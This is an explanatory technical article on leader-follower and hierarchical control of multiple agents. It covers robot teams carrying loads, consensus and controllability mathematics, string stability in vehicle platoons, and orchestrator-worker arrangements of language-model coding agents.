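# Leader-follower and hierarchical control of several AI agents acting together

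## What it means for one agent to direct others

Leader-follower control puts one agent in charge of others so that together they produce one result. Engineers use it for lorries that drive close behind a lead vehicle and for robots that move a load too heavy for one robot. More recently, software developers have applied it to language models, in which case one model receives a request and hands parts of it to others. The control is hierarchical when a leader takes direction from another leader. In all these cases, an agent is anything that takes in information and uses it to choose actions.

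Suppose four robots are carrying a table across a room and only the leader has the destination. The other three have no map and no radio. Each can measure how the table moves at its own grip, and each pushes the way the table is already going. *Force-Amplifying N-robot Transport System (Force-ANTS) for cooperative planar manipulation without communication* (Wang and Schwager, 2016) describes roughly this system, built with four robots and simulated with up to 1,000. It also describes a test in which a person led and three robots added to the person's force. *Communication-Free Obstacle Localization from Aggregate Wrench Measurements in Leader-Follower Cooperative Transport* (Kashiri, Mohan and Yazıcıoğlu, 2026) tests a later version in simulation. In that version, friction resists a load moving at velocity $v$ with a force $\mu v$, and each follower in a team of $N$ supplies $\mu v/N$. With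 four robots, the three followers cancel three quarters of the friction. At steady speed the leader pushes against the remaining quarter, and it alone sets the direction.

A language model might be asked to change the program behind a web shop so that it accepts orders from abroad. It gives the price calculation to one model, the checkout page to another and the invoices to a third. They all work on the same code base, the files that make up the program. The model that hands out the work is called an orchestrator, and the three that carry it out are called workers, or subagents.

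A leader is an agent whose state or instructions the other agents follow by design. A follower bases its actions on what the leader, or some agent between them, does or says. The joint action is the list of everything the agents do at one moment, and the outcome depends on the whole list. The table, for example, moves according to the sum of four forces and the turning moments they produce. Coupling is any way one agent's action changes what another agent faces. With the table, the coupling is mechanical. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of humanoid robots that work in groups, notes that carrying one object ties the robots' movements together, so that one can upset another's balance, and that a follower corrects its walk only after it senses the force the leader has caused. The workers are coupled through the files. When one of them changes a file, no force signals the change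 to the others, who may find out much later or never.

### Star, chain and tree

In a star, the leader deals with every follower directly. For example, Anthropic's documentation for its programming tool Claude Code describes a main agent that starts subagents, which report only to it. In a chain, each follower responds to the agent just ahead, as in a line of lorries, so only the first follower responds to the leader itself. In a tree, the leader's followers also lead agents of their own. If every leader directs three agents, the third level below the top has 27 workers while the top leader still deals with only three agents, but an instruction must pass through two intermediaries to reach a worker. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, summarises an experiment of this kind at the code-editor company Cursor, in which planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers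 executed them, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether the project was complete.

These shapes show who directs whom but not who affects whom, and much of the trouble with software agents comes from that difference. The three workers in the web shop form a star, with no line between any two of them, yet each can break the others' code. Messages may follow a third pattern. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) therefore treats control and information flow as separate axes. In some systems, agents can communicate only with their parent and children, while in others authority is hierarchical but agents can message one another freely. Claude Code has an experimental mode of the second kind, in which a lead assigns tasks but its teammates also message one another.

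### Why separate instructions are not enough

Giving each agent a good instruction can fail when the agents act together, because they may choose incompatible ways to carry it out. Suppose a pillar stands between a table and a door, and someone tells each of four robots separately to bring the table to the door without hitting anything. Two robots plan a route to the left of the pillar and two plan a route to the right. Any of the four plans would work if all the robots followed it, but with the robots split, their sideways forces cancel and the table goes straight into the pillar.

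In the web shop example, suppose each of the three workers must represent prices as either whole cents or decimal euros. The existing code doesn't settle which, and the program works only if all three choose the same one. If each picks at random with even odds, they agree in two of the eight possible combinations, or a quarter of the time. Better workers would not help, since neither convention is a mistake. Marking each worker separately would not help either. Suppose a working program scores 1, a broken one scores 0, and the score is the sum of three marks, each depending only on one worker's choice. Then the scores for all-cents and all-euros would have to add up to the same total as the scores for cents-cents-euros and euros-euros-cents, because both pairs of outcomes use each worker's two marks exactly once. The actual totals are 2 and 0, so separate marks cannot add up to the program's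 score.

Separate instructions are enough when the outcome splits into parts and no agent affects another's part, as in translating ten unrelated letters. Most tasks for which people want a leader don't divide this way.

### The decentralised decision model

The standard formal statement of the problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The definition below follows *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), though the framework dates from the early 2000s. There are $m$ agents and a set $S$ of possible world states. At each step, agent $i$ chooses an action $a^i$. The joint action $(a^1,\dots,a^m)$ moves the world from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a^1,\dots,a^m)$ and earns one reward, $R(s, a^1,\dots,a^m)$, for the whole group. Each agent then receives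 its own observation $o^i$, and $O(o^1,\dots,o^m \mid a^1,\dots,a^m, s')$ is the probability of each combination of observations.

| Element | Four robots and a table | Orchestrator and three workers |
|---|---|---|
| State $s$ | position, heading and velocity of the table; where the obstacles stand | contents of every file; messages not yet read |
| Action $a^i$ | force and torque at one grip | an edit, a test run or a message |
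| Observation $o^i$ | motion of that grip; obstacles close to it | the files that agent opened; the messages it received |
| Reward $R$ | progress towards the door, less a penalty for collisions | 1 if the finished program passes all its tests, otherwise 0 |

(The original model has finitely many states, so the table's position would have to go onto a grid.)

A local policy $\delta^i$ is a rule that takes everything agent $i$ has observed so far and returns its next action. The task is to find the set of local policies, one for each agent, with the highest expected total reward over $T$ steps:

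$$\max_{\delta^1,\dots,\delta^m} \; E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a^1_t, \dots, a^m_t)\right]$$

All the agents share one reward, so the model contains no conflict of interest. The problem is hard because each agent acts on its own observations and not on those of the others. The leader's information can be limited too. In the system that Kashiri and colleagues describe, a follower may detect an obstacle that the leader cannot, and the leader senses only the combined push of all the followers, as two components of force and one of torque, regardless of the team's size.

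A single agent that sees the full state can solve the planning problem in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For two or more agents with partial views, Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case, and an exact algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. With two possible observations, two actions and five steps, for example, each agent has 62 possible observation histories and $2^{62}$ local policies, so a pair of agents has about $2 \times 10^{37}$ joint policies. A single agent with a partial view also has many policies, but it can compress its history into one estimate of the state and plan from that. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that such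 an estimate is not generally available to several agents. The right action for one of them also depends on what the others have seen.

This result concerns exact planning in the worst case. Working systems mostly avoid the search by having the designer fix the followers' policies in advance, as with the $\mu v/N$ rule. This leaves the leader with a much smaller problem.

### One person, several systems

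The model so far leaves out the person who wants the task done. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify delegation to AI systems by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, listing the humans first. In single/multi delegation, one human stakeholder delegates to several AI systems. The "one" may be an institution if it is united enough for an AI system to model it as a single person.

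Critch and Krueger count a group of AI systems as several rather than one when the systems are operationally separate, meaning that a lot of information flows between the sensors, processors and actuators inside each unit and comparatively little flows between units. Language-model workers fit this description well. According to Anthropic's documentation, each teammate has its own context window (the text a model can take in at once), and the lead's conversation history does not carry over to it. If the customer told the orchestrator to use cents and the orchestrator left that out of its instructions, the workers do not have that information. Critch and Krueger warn against treating such a group as a single agent for convenience, because that hides the work of dividing responsibilities and balancing each unit's autonomy against the functioning of the whole.

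They also state more generally that instructing $N$ systems to serve one person does not reduce to $N$ problems of instructing one system, because the systems also need a way to avoid interfering with each other. They suggest a coordinator, a system whose only actions are messages to the others. In the web shop, a coordinator that sends the word "cents" to three workers raises the chance that they agree from one in four to certainty. This works only because the workers' policies respond to the message, so the power of such a leader depends entirely on its followers' policies.

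Agents in the basic Dec-POMDP cannot explicitly share information, as *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) observes, so a coordinator's message has to be modeled as an action that changes the state and, through the state, what the recipient observes. Critch and Krueger accept that treatment but think communication probably deserves its own place in the theory, since a message is often meant to affect only the recipient's internal workings. They proposed the coordinator as a research direction, with no theorem or experiment behind it. They also discuss chains of reporting and whether a system's purpose carries over to the systems it creates. An orchestrator that only assigns tasks and reads reports comes close to their description of a coordinator, but one that also edits files does not, and neither does the lead robot, which also handles the table.

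### What a leader can supply

A leader may supply a signal to track. The follower measures the signal, such as the lead lorry's speed or the table's velocity, and acts to match or reinforce it. This works without language because the follower does not need to know where the group is going. The signal must, however, arrive soon enough and with little enough noise for the follower to act on it.

A leader can also direct others through commitment, by fixing its own action first and not revising it, so that the followers choose their best replies to it. Game theorists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium. For example, an orchestrator might specify how the rest of the program calls the price calculation and lock that file, after which each worker can do whatever suits its own part. Commitment also works when followers have their own aims, a case the one-reward model leaves out. For instance,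 a road operator publishes a toll, and each driver takes the route that is best for that driver.

A leader can also give a follower part of the goal as a subtask, say what counts as finishing it, and let the follower decide how to do it. The contract net is an old scheme for this, and Moore describes it as a classic pattern of central control. A manager announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the manager awards it to the best bidder. The result depends on how well the leader has divided the goal, because followers can each complete their subtasks perfectly and still not achieve it.

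In practice, a leader often does more than one of these. The orchestrator makes a commitment when it locks the price file, then sets a subtask when it assigns the checkout page.

### What equals do instead

A group can also do without a leader. In a consensus algorithm, each agent repeatedly shifts its own value towards those of its neighbours until they all agree. Suppose four robots prefer headings of 0, 0, 20 and 40 degrees, and in every round each moves halfway to the group's average of 15. The spread falls from 40 degrees to 20, then 10, then 5. Averaging doesn't work for choosing which side of the pillar to pass, because the mean of left and right is straight ahead. The robots need to vote on that, and because there are four of them, they also need a rule for ties.

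Agents of equal rank working on the same code base usually divide the work by claiming tasks. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes how 16 language-model agents were set to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, with no orchestrator directing them. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software forced the later one to pick another. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which was in effect a single task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini got them making progress again without appointing a leader. He divided the problem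 himself by having an existing compiler handle a random majority of the kernel's files, so that different agents ran into different bugs.

Engineers at Cursor also began with agents of equal status that coordinated through locks. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting, and some failed while still holding a lock. The engineers then tried letting agents read freely and rejecting a write if the files had changed since the agent read them. This was more robust, but the agents kept to small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts. Cursor then split the agents into planners and workers.

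## How followers track a leader by feedback

A consensus algorithm becomes a leader-follower scheme when one agent stops averaging. That agent sets its own course, the others keep moving towards their neighbours, and at least one of them has the leader as a neighbour. Let $x_i$ be the state of follower $i$, such as its position along a road, and let $x_0$ be the leader's state. The standard rule sets the rate at which follower $i$ moves:

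$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}(x_j - x_i) + b_i(x_0 - x_i)$$

The weight $a_{ij}$ is positive if follower $i$ can measure follower $j$ and zero otherwise, and $b_i$ is positive if follower $i$ can measure the leader and zero otherwise. Every term is a difference, so a follower needs only the gaps to its neighbours, not a map. Olfati-Saber and Murray analysed the older, leaderless version in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004) and linked the speed of agreement to an eigenvalue of the network.

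A group without a leader settles on a weighted average of its agents' starting values. *On the duality between consensus problems and Markov processes* (2025) gives a formula for calculating the weights from the links between agents. If one agent responds to nobody but its influence reaches everybody, its weight is one and all the other weights are zero. Leadership is therefore an extreme case of consensus, and the leader's weight stays at one even if its signal is false.

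### The error equation

Define each follower's error as $e_i = x_i - x_0$. Since $x_j - x_i = e_j - e_i$, subtracting the leader's velocity from the rule gives

$$\dot{e}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}(e_j - e_i) - b_i e_i - \dot{x}_0$$

or, for all followers together,

$$\dot{e} = -He - \dot{x}_0 \mathbf{1}, \qquad H = L + B$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and $L$ is the graph Laplacian of the links between followers. Row $i$ of $L$ has the sum of that follower's weights $a_{ij}$ on the diagonal and $-a_{ij}$ in column $j$. $B$ is a diagonal matrix of the links to the leader, $b_i$. Control theorists also call $H$ the grounded Laplacian, because deleting the leader's row and column from the whole network's Laplacian leaves $H$.

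Suppose the leader stands still and the links between followers work equally in both directions, so that $H$ is symmetric. The sum of the squared errors then falls at twice the rate

$$e^T H e = \sum_{\text{linked pairs}} a_{ij}(e_i - e_j)^2 + \sum_i b_i e_i^2$$

This is zero only if linked followers have equal errors and every follower that sees the leader has no error. When a path of links joins each follower to the leader, both conditions can hold only if all the errors are zero, so the group always ends up at the leader. Two followers with no such path can settle permanently at the same wrong position. If links are one-way, the leader's influence must be able to reach every follower, either directly or through other followers.

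The eigenvalues of $H$ determine how fast the errors shrink. An eigenvector of $H$ is a pattern of errors that keeps its proportions as it decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. When $H$ is symmetric, any starting error is a sum of these patterns. Those with large eigenvalues vanish quickly, so after a while the smallest eigenvalue determines how fast the remaining error shrinks.

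### Three followers, arranged in two ways

Take three followers and let every link have a weight of 1. If all three see the leader and none of them measures another, $H$ is the identity matrix and all its eigenvalues are 1. Now put them in a line in which only the first sees the leader and neighbours exchange positions:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

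The eigenvalues are about 0.198, 1.555 and 3.247. In the error pattern that shrinks most slowly, all three followers err in the same direction, and the last one's error is about 2.2 times the first one's. This pattern takes about 23 time units to shrink to a hundredth of its size, compared with 4.6 for the errors when all three followers see the leader.

The line is slow because the agent behind the first follower pulls on it as well as the leader ahead. Without a leader, the same four agents in a line would agree at a rate of 0.586, about three times as fast, because all four could move toward a value between their starting points. With two-way links, following a motionless leader is never faster than reaching agreement in the same network without one, but it lets the leader set the final value.

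Large groups are slower still unless the leader's links grow in number with the group. The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric $H$ cannot exceed the average of the $b_i$ over all followers, which is 1/3 in the line of three. If the leader has links of weight 1 to five followers out of 100, the rate is at most 0.05, whatever the links among the followers. The rule above assumes that a command sets a follower's speed directly. *Scale Fragilities in Localized Consensus Dynamics* (2022) uses the eigenvalue bound to prove that if commands instead act on the third derivative of position (the rate of change of acceleration) or a higher one, no fixed rule of this type stays stable as the group grows. The proof assumes two-way links, with limits on their weights and on the number per agent.

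### Lag behind a moving leader

When the leader moves at a constant speed $v$, the followers eventually match its speed but stay behind it. Setting $\dot{e} = 0$ gives $e = -vH^{-1}\mathbf{1}$. If all three followers see the leader, each lags by $v$, the distance the leader covers in one time unit.

One can find the lags in the line by starting at the back. The last follower moves at speed $v$ only if its gap to the follower ahead is $v$. The middle follower must also move at $v$ while the last one holds it back by $v$, so its gap to the first follower must be $2v$. By the same reasoning, the first follower trails the leader by $3v$. Adding the gaps gives total lags of $3v$, $5v$ and $6v$ for the first, middle and last followers. With ten followers, the last would be $55v$ behind the leader.

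If each follower responds only to the agent ahead, the lags fall to $v$, $2v$ and $3v$, because the agents behind no longer pull it back. This doesn't determine whether a disturbance grows as it passes down the line. The lag disappears if every follower also knows the leader's speed and adds it to its own, since the term $-\dot{x}_0\mathbf{1}$ then cancels.

### How much delay the followers can tolerate

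Suppose each measured gap reaches the follower $\tau$ time units late. The follower continues to correct an error that has already gone, and it overshoots. An error pattern $z$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ now obeys $\dot{z}(t) = -\lambda z(t-\tau)$. The steady oscillation $z = \cos \lambda t$ satisfies this equation exactly when $\lambda\tau = \pi/2$, that is, when the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. With a shorter delay the swings die out, and with a longer one they grow. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue reaches the limit first, so a group with symmetric $H$ is stable if

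$$\tau < \frac{\pi}{2\lambda_{\max}}$$

Olfati-Saber and Murray proved this delay limit for groups without a leader, as *Consensus dynamics and coherence in hierarchical small-world networks* (2023) recounts. *Robustness of Leader-Follower Networked Dynamical Systems* (2016) uses the same expression for groups with a leader, taking the eigenvalue from $H$. The limit is about 1.57 time units for the three followers that all see the leader and 0.48 for the line.

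The line would be as fast as the other arrangement if every weight were multiplied by about five, but this would cut the delay limit to just under 0.1. Adding links can also lower the delay limit. If three followers that already see the leader start to measure one another as well, the smallest eigenvalue stays at 1 but the largest rises to 4, and the delay limit falls from 1.57 to 0.39.

The formula assumes a single fixed delay. *On the duality between consensus problems and Markov processes* covers a more general case where an agent's motion depends on a spread of past values, and derives conditions under which the group still agrees.

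Agents that act in rounds face a similar limit even if their information isn't delayed. If a follower moves in each round by $h$ times the sum in the rule, each round multiplies an error pattern by $1 - h\lambda$, so the pattern shrinks only if $h\lambda$ is below 2. In the line of three, $h$ must be below about 0.62 for every pattern to shrink. At $h = 1$, the fastest pattern would reverse its sign and more than double in size every round.

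### Which agents can steer the rest

An operator may want to do more than gather the followers around the leader, such as sending one of two followers to the left and the other to the right by moving only the leader. A network is controllable if suitable movements of the leader can bring the followers from any starting positions to any final ones. Tanner (2004), in *On the Controllability of Nearest Neighbor Interconnections*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for controllability in terms of eigenvectors.

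*Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective* (Rahmani, Ji and colleagues, 2009) connected those conditions to the symmetry of the network. The followers move according to $\dot{x} = -Hx + bx_0$, where $b$ is the column of links to the leader. With two-way links and one leader, the network is controllable exactly when no eigenvector of $H$ is perpendicular to $b$. If $H$ has a repeated eigenvalue, the network is not controllable, because some combination of two eigenvectors for that eigenvalue is itself an eigenvector perpendicular to $b$.

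Two identical followers with identical links to the leader show what goes wrong. They obey $\dot{x}_1 = x_0 - x_1$ and $\dot{x}_2 = x_0 - x_2$, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x_1 - x_2) = -(x_1 - x_2)$$

The leader's position cancels out, so the distance between the two followers shrinks at the same rate however the leader moves, and if they start together they stay together. Rahmani and colleagues proved more generally that a network is not controllable if one can swap followers without changing the links among them or their links to the leader. A ring with one leader is therefore never controllable, because the followers on its two sides always mirror each other.

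The followers therefore track the leader fastest when all three see it, but that arrangement is also the hardest to steer, while the slower line is fully controllable. More generally, a single leader with equal links to every follower can control only their average position, because the entries of every eigenvector of $H$ except the uniform one then sum to zero. This holds even if the links among the followers have no symmetry, and Rahmani and colleagues use such a case to show that a lack of symmetry does not guarantee control. If all agents are linked to each other, the network is controllable only when all but one of them are leaders.

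*Interacting with networks* (Egerstedt, Martini and colleagues, 2012) describes what a leader can still control. It sorts the followers into cells so that all members of a cell have the same number of neighbours in each of the other cells, with the leader in a cell of its own. Members of a cell converge on one another whatever the leader does, so the leader can steer at most the average of each cell. In one of the paper's simulations, the leader swings back and forth in front of six followers. Three of them end up moving together, two others form a pair, and the sixth moves separately, so the leader can control at most three quantities instead of six.

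These results depend on the leader having one state that affects every linked follower in the same way. If one of the two followers responded twice as strongly as the other, the leader could move them to different states. An orchestrator can do this more simply by sending two workers different messages, which lets it control each one separately. It has the same limit only when it sends one instruction to workers that run on the same model and have seen the same material.

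Rahmani and colleagues prove that a leader can bring a controllable group to agreement arbitrarily quickly, so the smallest eigenvalue limits the speed only when the leader stands still or moves steadily. However, the leader's signal in their proof depends on the whole network and on every follower's starting position, and they place no bound on how far the leader may have to move. A real robot would often lack that information or be unable to make the movement.

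### Where to put the leader

The best place for a leader depends on whether the group should follow it closely or take up arbitrary positions. The table compares three places for the leader in a line of five agents with two-way links of weight 1.

| Leader's place | Smallest eigenvalue of $H$ | Largest lag | Delay limit | Controllable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 0.121 | $10v$ | 0.44 | yes |
| Second | 0.198 | $6v$ | 0.48 | yes |
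| Middle | 0.382 | $3v$ | 0.60 | no |

The middle is best for speed, lag and delay, but a leader there cannot steer the two halves separately. Rahmani and colleagues expect this conflict in general, because a leader with many links speeds up agreement but also makes a symmetry more likely. If only tracking matters, one agent can be the best leader for convergence speed, delay and resistance to disturbances at once, and *Robustness of Leader-Follower Networked Dynamical Systems* gives sufficient conditions for this. For larger networks, *Clustering as a means of leader selection in consensus networks* (2019) proposes dividing the network into clusters to choose leaders, and it also measures speed by the smallest eigenvalue of $H$.

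Checking for symmetry by eye is an unreliable way to choose a leader. Rahmani and colleagues state that a line with an even number of agents is controllable from any position, but this is wrong for a line of six with the leader in second place. No swap of followers leaves this network unchanged, yet the leader lacks full control. If $y$ is the lone follower on one side and $z_1$ to $z_4$ are the four on the other, counting away from the leader, then the leader's position cancels from the equation for $z_1 + z_2 - z_4 - y$, which decays to zero whatever the leader does. The later article by Egerstedt and colleagues gives a rule that covers this case. A leader at the head of several separate chains lacks full control if the length of every chain is one more than a multiple of three, and here the lengths are one and four. For any particular network, computing the eigenvectors of $H$ shows whether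 the leader has full control.

### How many agents need to know the goal

So far the links have been fixed, but robots with short-range sensors lose a link when they move too far apart. Dimarogonas, Gustavi and colleagues (2008), in *On the Number of Leaders Needed to Ensure Network Connectivity*, asked how many members of such a group must know the destination. In their model, every robot moves towards all the robots within its sensor range $\Delta$. The leaders are also pulled towards the goal with a strength of $a$ times their distance from it, while the followers do not know the goal. The error equation has the same form as before, with the goal in place of $x_0$ and $b_i = a$ for each leader. Unlike the leader in the standard rule, these leaders respond to their followers, which slow their progress towards the goal.

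If all the robots start within range of one another, no link breaks as long as

$$N_l + N_f \ge \frac{a\, d_{\max}}{\Delta}$$

where $N_l$ and $N_f$ are the numbers of leaders and followers and $d_{\max}$ is the greatest starting distance from the goal. The reason is that the goal pulls a leader away from a follower at a speed of at most $a\,d_{\max}$, while the attraction among all $N$ robots closes a gap $\delta$ at speed $N\delta$. Dimarogonas and colleagues present this as a bound on the number of leaders, but only the total matters in it, so in a large enough team one informed robot will do. With a sensor range of 10 and a greatest distance of 20, a pull of 3 calls for six robots and a pull of 8 for sixteen.

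In a simulation of two leaders and five followers with a range of 10, the condition held at $a = 3$ and all the agents reached the goal. At $a = 8$ the condition failed and some links broke, but the followers caught up and all the links had formed again by about time 0.46. At $a = 10$ the leaders lost every follower by about time 0.14 and arrived without them. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and rather conservative.

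The conditions are stricter when some leaders and followers start out of each other's range. The leaders must not outnumber the followers, and $a$ must be at least $N_f - N_l$, so that leaders further back move fast enough to stay with those in front. To guarantee a link between a leader and a follower, the number of followers the leader can see plus the number of leaders the follower can see must be at least $N/2 + ad/(2\Delta)$, where $N$ is the size of the team and $d$ is the goal's coordinate. In a simulation with four leaders and five followers, the group stayed together with a sensor range of 6. When only the range was changed, to 4, the last link between leaders and followers broke at about time 0.24.

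An alternative is to give the leaders a better control law so that they actively hold the group together. In *Leader-follower Formation Control with Prescribed Performance Guarantees*, Chen and Dimarogonas limit the error in each gap and tighten that limit over time. The followers keep to the standard rule and have no information about the limits. Each leader adds a push that depends on the gaps to its own neighbours and grows without bound as the error in one of those gaps nears its limit. For networks without loops, Chen and Dimarogonas prove that the error in every gap stays within its limit, including gaps between two followers, provided the limits tighten no faster than a rate set by the network and the leaders' places in it.

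Chen and Dimarogonas (2023) point out in *On Topological Conditions for Enabling Transient Control in Leader-follower Networks* that controllability is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping errors within limits along the way. For example, a leader may be able to bring every follower to its final position but still let two of them collide on the way.

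## How errors grow along a chain of followers

A follower that tracks well by itself can still amplify a disturbance as it passes it on. If the lead lorry in a platoon brakes lightly, the second may brake a little harder and the third harder again, until one near the back has to stop. The group may still be stable in the sense of the error equation, because the gaps all eventually return to normal, but lorries could collide before they do.

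### Bounding the error of a whole formation

*Leader-to-Formation Stability* (2004), by Tanner, Pappas and Kumar, estimates how much a leader's behaviour can disturb the spacing of the group behind it. The idea appeared in simpler form two years earlier. Let $z(t)$ collect the errors in all the gaps, and let $u(t)$ be the leader's input, such as its speed. Tanner and Pappas, in *Formation Input-to-State Stability*, call a formation stable if

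$$\|z(t)\| \le \beta(\|z(0)\|, t) + \gamma\left(\max_{\tau \le t} \|u(\tau)\|\right)$$

The term $\beta$ depends on how far out of place the agents start, and it fades to zero with time. The term $\gamma$ depends only on the largest input so far, and in a linear system it equals that input times a fixed gain. If the gain is 2 seconds and the leader never exceeds 1 metre per second, the error ends up at no more than 2 metres. A designer can keep the error within half a metre by holding the leader below 0.25 metres per second.

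When one follower tracks another, the error of the agent ahead is the input to the next link, so gains multiply along the chain. A gain of 1.1 per link turns an error of 1 metre into 2.59 metres after ten links, and a gain of 0.95 turns it into 0.60 metres. In a star, every follower is one link from the leader, so gains don't multiply, but the total error still grows as followers are added. If the links form a loop, an agent's error comes back to it. For this case, Tanner, Kumar and Pappas prove a bound in *Stability Properties of Interconnected Vehicles* that holds if the product of the gains around the loop is below 1. They also conclude that deeper formations have larger gains.

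Tanner and Pappas compare two formations of three agents on a line. In both, a follower moves at $k$ times its distance from its target position. In the chain, the last agent follows the middle one. In the alternative, both followers track the leader directly, one at distance $d$ and the other at $2d$, so the shape is the same and only the links differ. The gains from the leader's speed to the formation error are

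$$\gamma_{\text{chain}} = \frac{6 + 6k\theta + \theta}{k\theta^2}, \qquad \gamma_{\text{direct}} = \frac{2}{k\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst picks. A higher value lowers the gain but makes the bound on the starting error fade more slowly. With $k = 1$ and $\theta = 1/2$, the gain is 38 for the chain and 4 for the direct arrangement. For any $k$ and $\theta$, the chain's gain is at least 3.5 times that of the direct arrangement.

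Most of that difference comes from the method rather than the formation. The tighter formulas in the later paper by Tanner and colleagues reduce the chain's bound from 38 to 10. Solving the equations directly gives 2 for both arrangements. A leader moving at speed 1 leaves each follower one unit short of its target, and no other motion within that speed limit produces a larger error. Lag does add up from link to link in the chain, but its effect is smaller. The bounds are therefore safe to design with, but they overstate how much worse one arrangement is than another.

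### A stricter demand

A formation can satisfy this definition even if errors grow at every link. *Input-to-state Stability on Formation Graphs* (2002) distinguishes the method from string stability, which requires that errors not grow. The method measures the growth and bounds the worst case but does not require errors to shrink.

Engineers usually define it by frequency. One can break any disturbance down into waves, some slow and some fast. When the car ahead speeds up and slows down in a steady wave, a linear follower does the same at the same frequency, but the height of its wave may differ. Write $|T(j\omega)|$ for the ratio of the follower's wave to the wave ahead at frequency $\omega$, in radians per second. A line of identical followers is string stable if

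$$|T(j\omega)| \le 1 \quad \text{for every } \omega$$

Ten followers with a peak gain of 1.1 fail this test, yet they have a perfectly good finite bound. So do fifty, for which the product is about 117. What they lack is one bound that holds for a line of any length. (The test compares steady waves. A sudden jolt mixes many frequencies, and its highest point can still grow at a link where no single wave does.)

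### Why a constant distance cannot work

Suppose a car tries to stay exactly 5 metres behind the car ahead, which speeds up from 20 to 21 metres per second. The follower takes a moment to respond and falls a metre further back. To get back to 5 metres, it must drive faster than 21 metres per second for a while. The next follower must match this larger change of speed and also close the gap that opens before it responds.

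Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, prove that no linear controller avoids this if each car measures only its distance to the car ahead. Let $H$ describe how a car's position responds to its controls, and let $K$ be the controller. If $E_i$ is the error in the gap ahead of car $i$, the controller moves that car by $HKE_i$. The gap error is the movement of the car ahead minus the car's own movement, so $E_i = HKE_{i-1} - HKE_i$, which gives

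$$E_i = T E_{i-1}, \qquad T = \frac{HK}{1 + HK}$$

A car's controls set its acceleration, which adds up to speed, which adds up to position. Because of this double accumulation, $HK$ is enormous for very slow waves and $T$ is close to 1, so slow errors pass along the line almost unchanged. At high frequencies the car is too sluggish to follow and $T$ falls towards zero. Seiler and colleagues then apply a known theorem about such systems:

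$$\int_0^\infty \ln|T(j\omega)| \, \frac{d\omega}{\omega^2} \ge 0$$

The logarithm is negative wherever errors shrink, as they do at high frequencies. Since the total cannot be negative, errors must grow at some other frequency. Tuning the controller can move or flatten the peak but not remove it.

In Seiler and colleagues' worked example, the peak gain is 1.21, for waves that repeat about every 7 seconds. Such a wave more than doubles between the first gap and the fifth. They also simulated six cars that start 5 metres apart while the leader accelerates to 20 metres per second over 12 seconds. The cars furthest from the leader had the largest peak errors. They note that with more cars, either the rear ones reach the limits of their engines and brakes or cars collide.

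According to *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* (2018), identical vehicles cannot achieve string stability with a linear controller that uses only the relative distances to a few vehicles directly ahead. If each car also responds to the car behind, giving equal weight to both gaps, the line behaves rather like a row of springs. A steady push on the last car then shifts every gap by the same amount, so the total error grows with the length of the line. Seiler and colleagues proved this for controllers without integral action, a correction that keeps building for as long as an error lasts. They left open whether adding it would solve the problem.

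### Broadcasting the leader's position

One repair is for the leader to send its position to every follower by radio. Each follower then corrects a mixture of two errors, its distance from the car ahead and its distance from where it should be relative to the leader. If $K_p$ and $K_l$ are the controllers for these two errors, the gain per link becomes

$$T_{lp} = \frac{HK_p}{1 + H(K_p + K_l)}$$

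When each car also knows the leader's position, the gain no longer has to equal 1 for very slow waves. Seiler and colleagues split their original controller equally between the error relative to the car ahead and the error relative to the leader, which halves the gain at every frequency. The peak gain drops from 1.21 to 0.605, so after four links a wave at the peak frequency has 13% of its original height. They also prove that the effect of disturbances on the gaps then stays below a fixed limit however many cars join. Without the leader's position, that effect exceeds any limit once the platoon is long enough.

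If followers tracked only the leader, no error would pass down the line, but a car would not react when the one ahead slowed unexpectedly. Tracking both the leader and the car ahead gives up some protection against growing errors to keep some protection against a collision with the car ahead.

### Keeping a time gap

Another fix, which needs no radio, is for each car to aim to stay a fixed time behind the car ahead, so that its target distance grows with its speed. With a time gap of 1 second, the target distance grows by a metre when traffic speeds up from 20 to 21 metres per second, so the follower that fell back a metre during that change does not need to catch up.

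Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, use a simple model of such a controller. Adaptive cruise control is a common feature that holds a gap to the car ahead with the car's own sensors. Apart from a sensor delay, the model is

$$\dot{v} = k_1(s - \eta - t_h v) + k_2(v_{\text{ahead}} - v)$$

where $s$ is the distance to the car ahead, $\eta$ is the distance to keep at a standstill and $t_h$ is the time gap. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the car reacts to errors in distance and speed. Without delay, comparing the heights of the speed waves shows that none of them grows exactly when

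$$k_1 t_h^2 + 2k_2 t_h \ge 2$$

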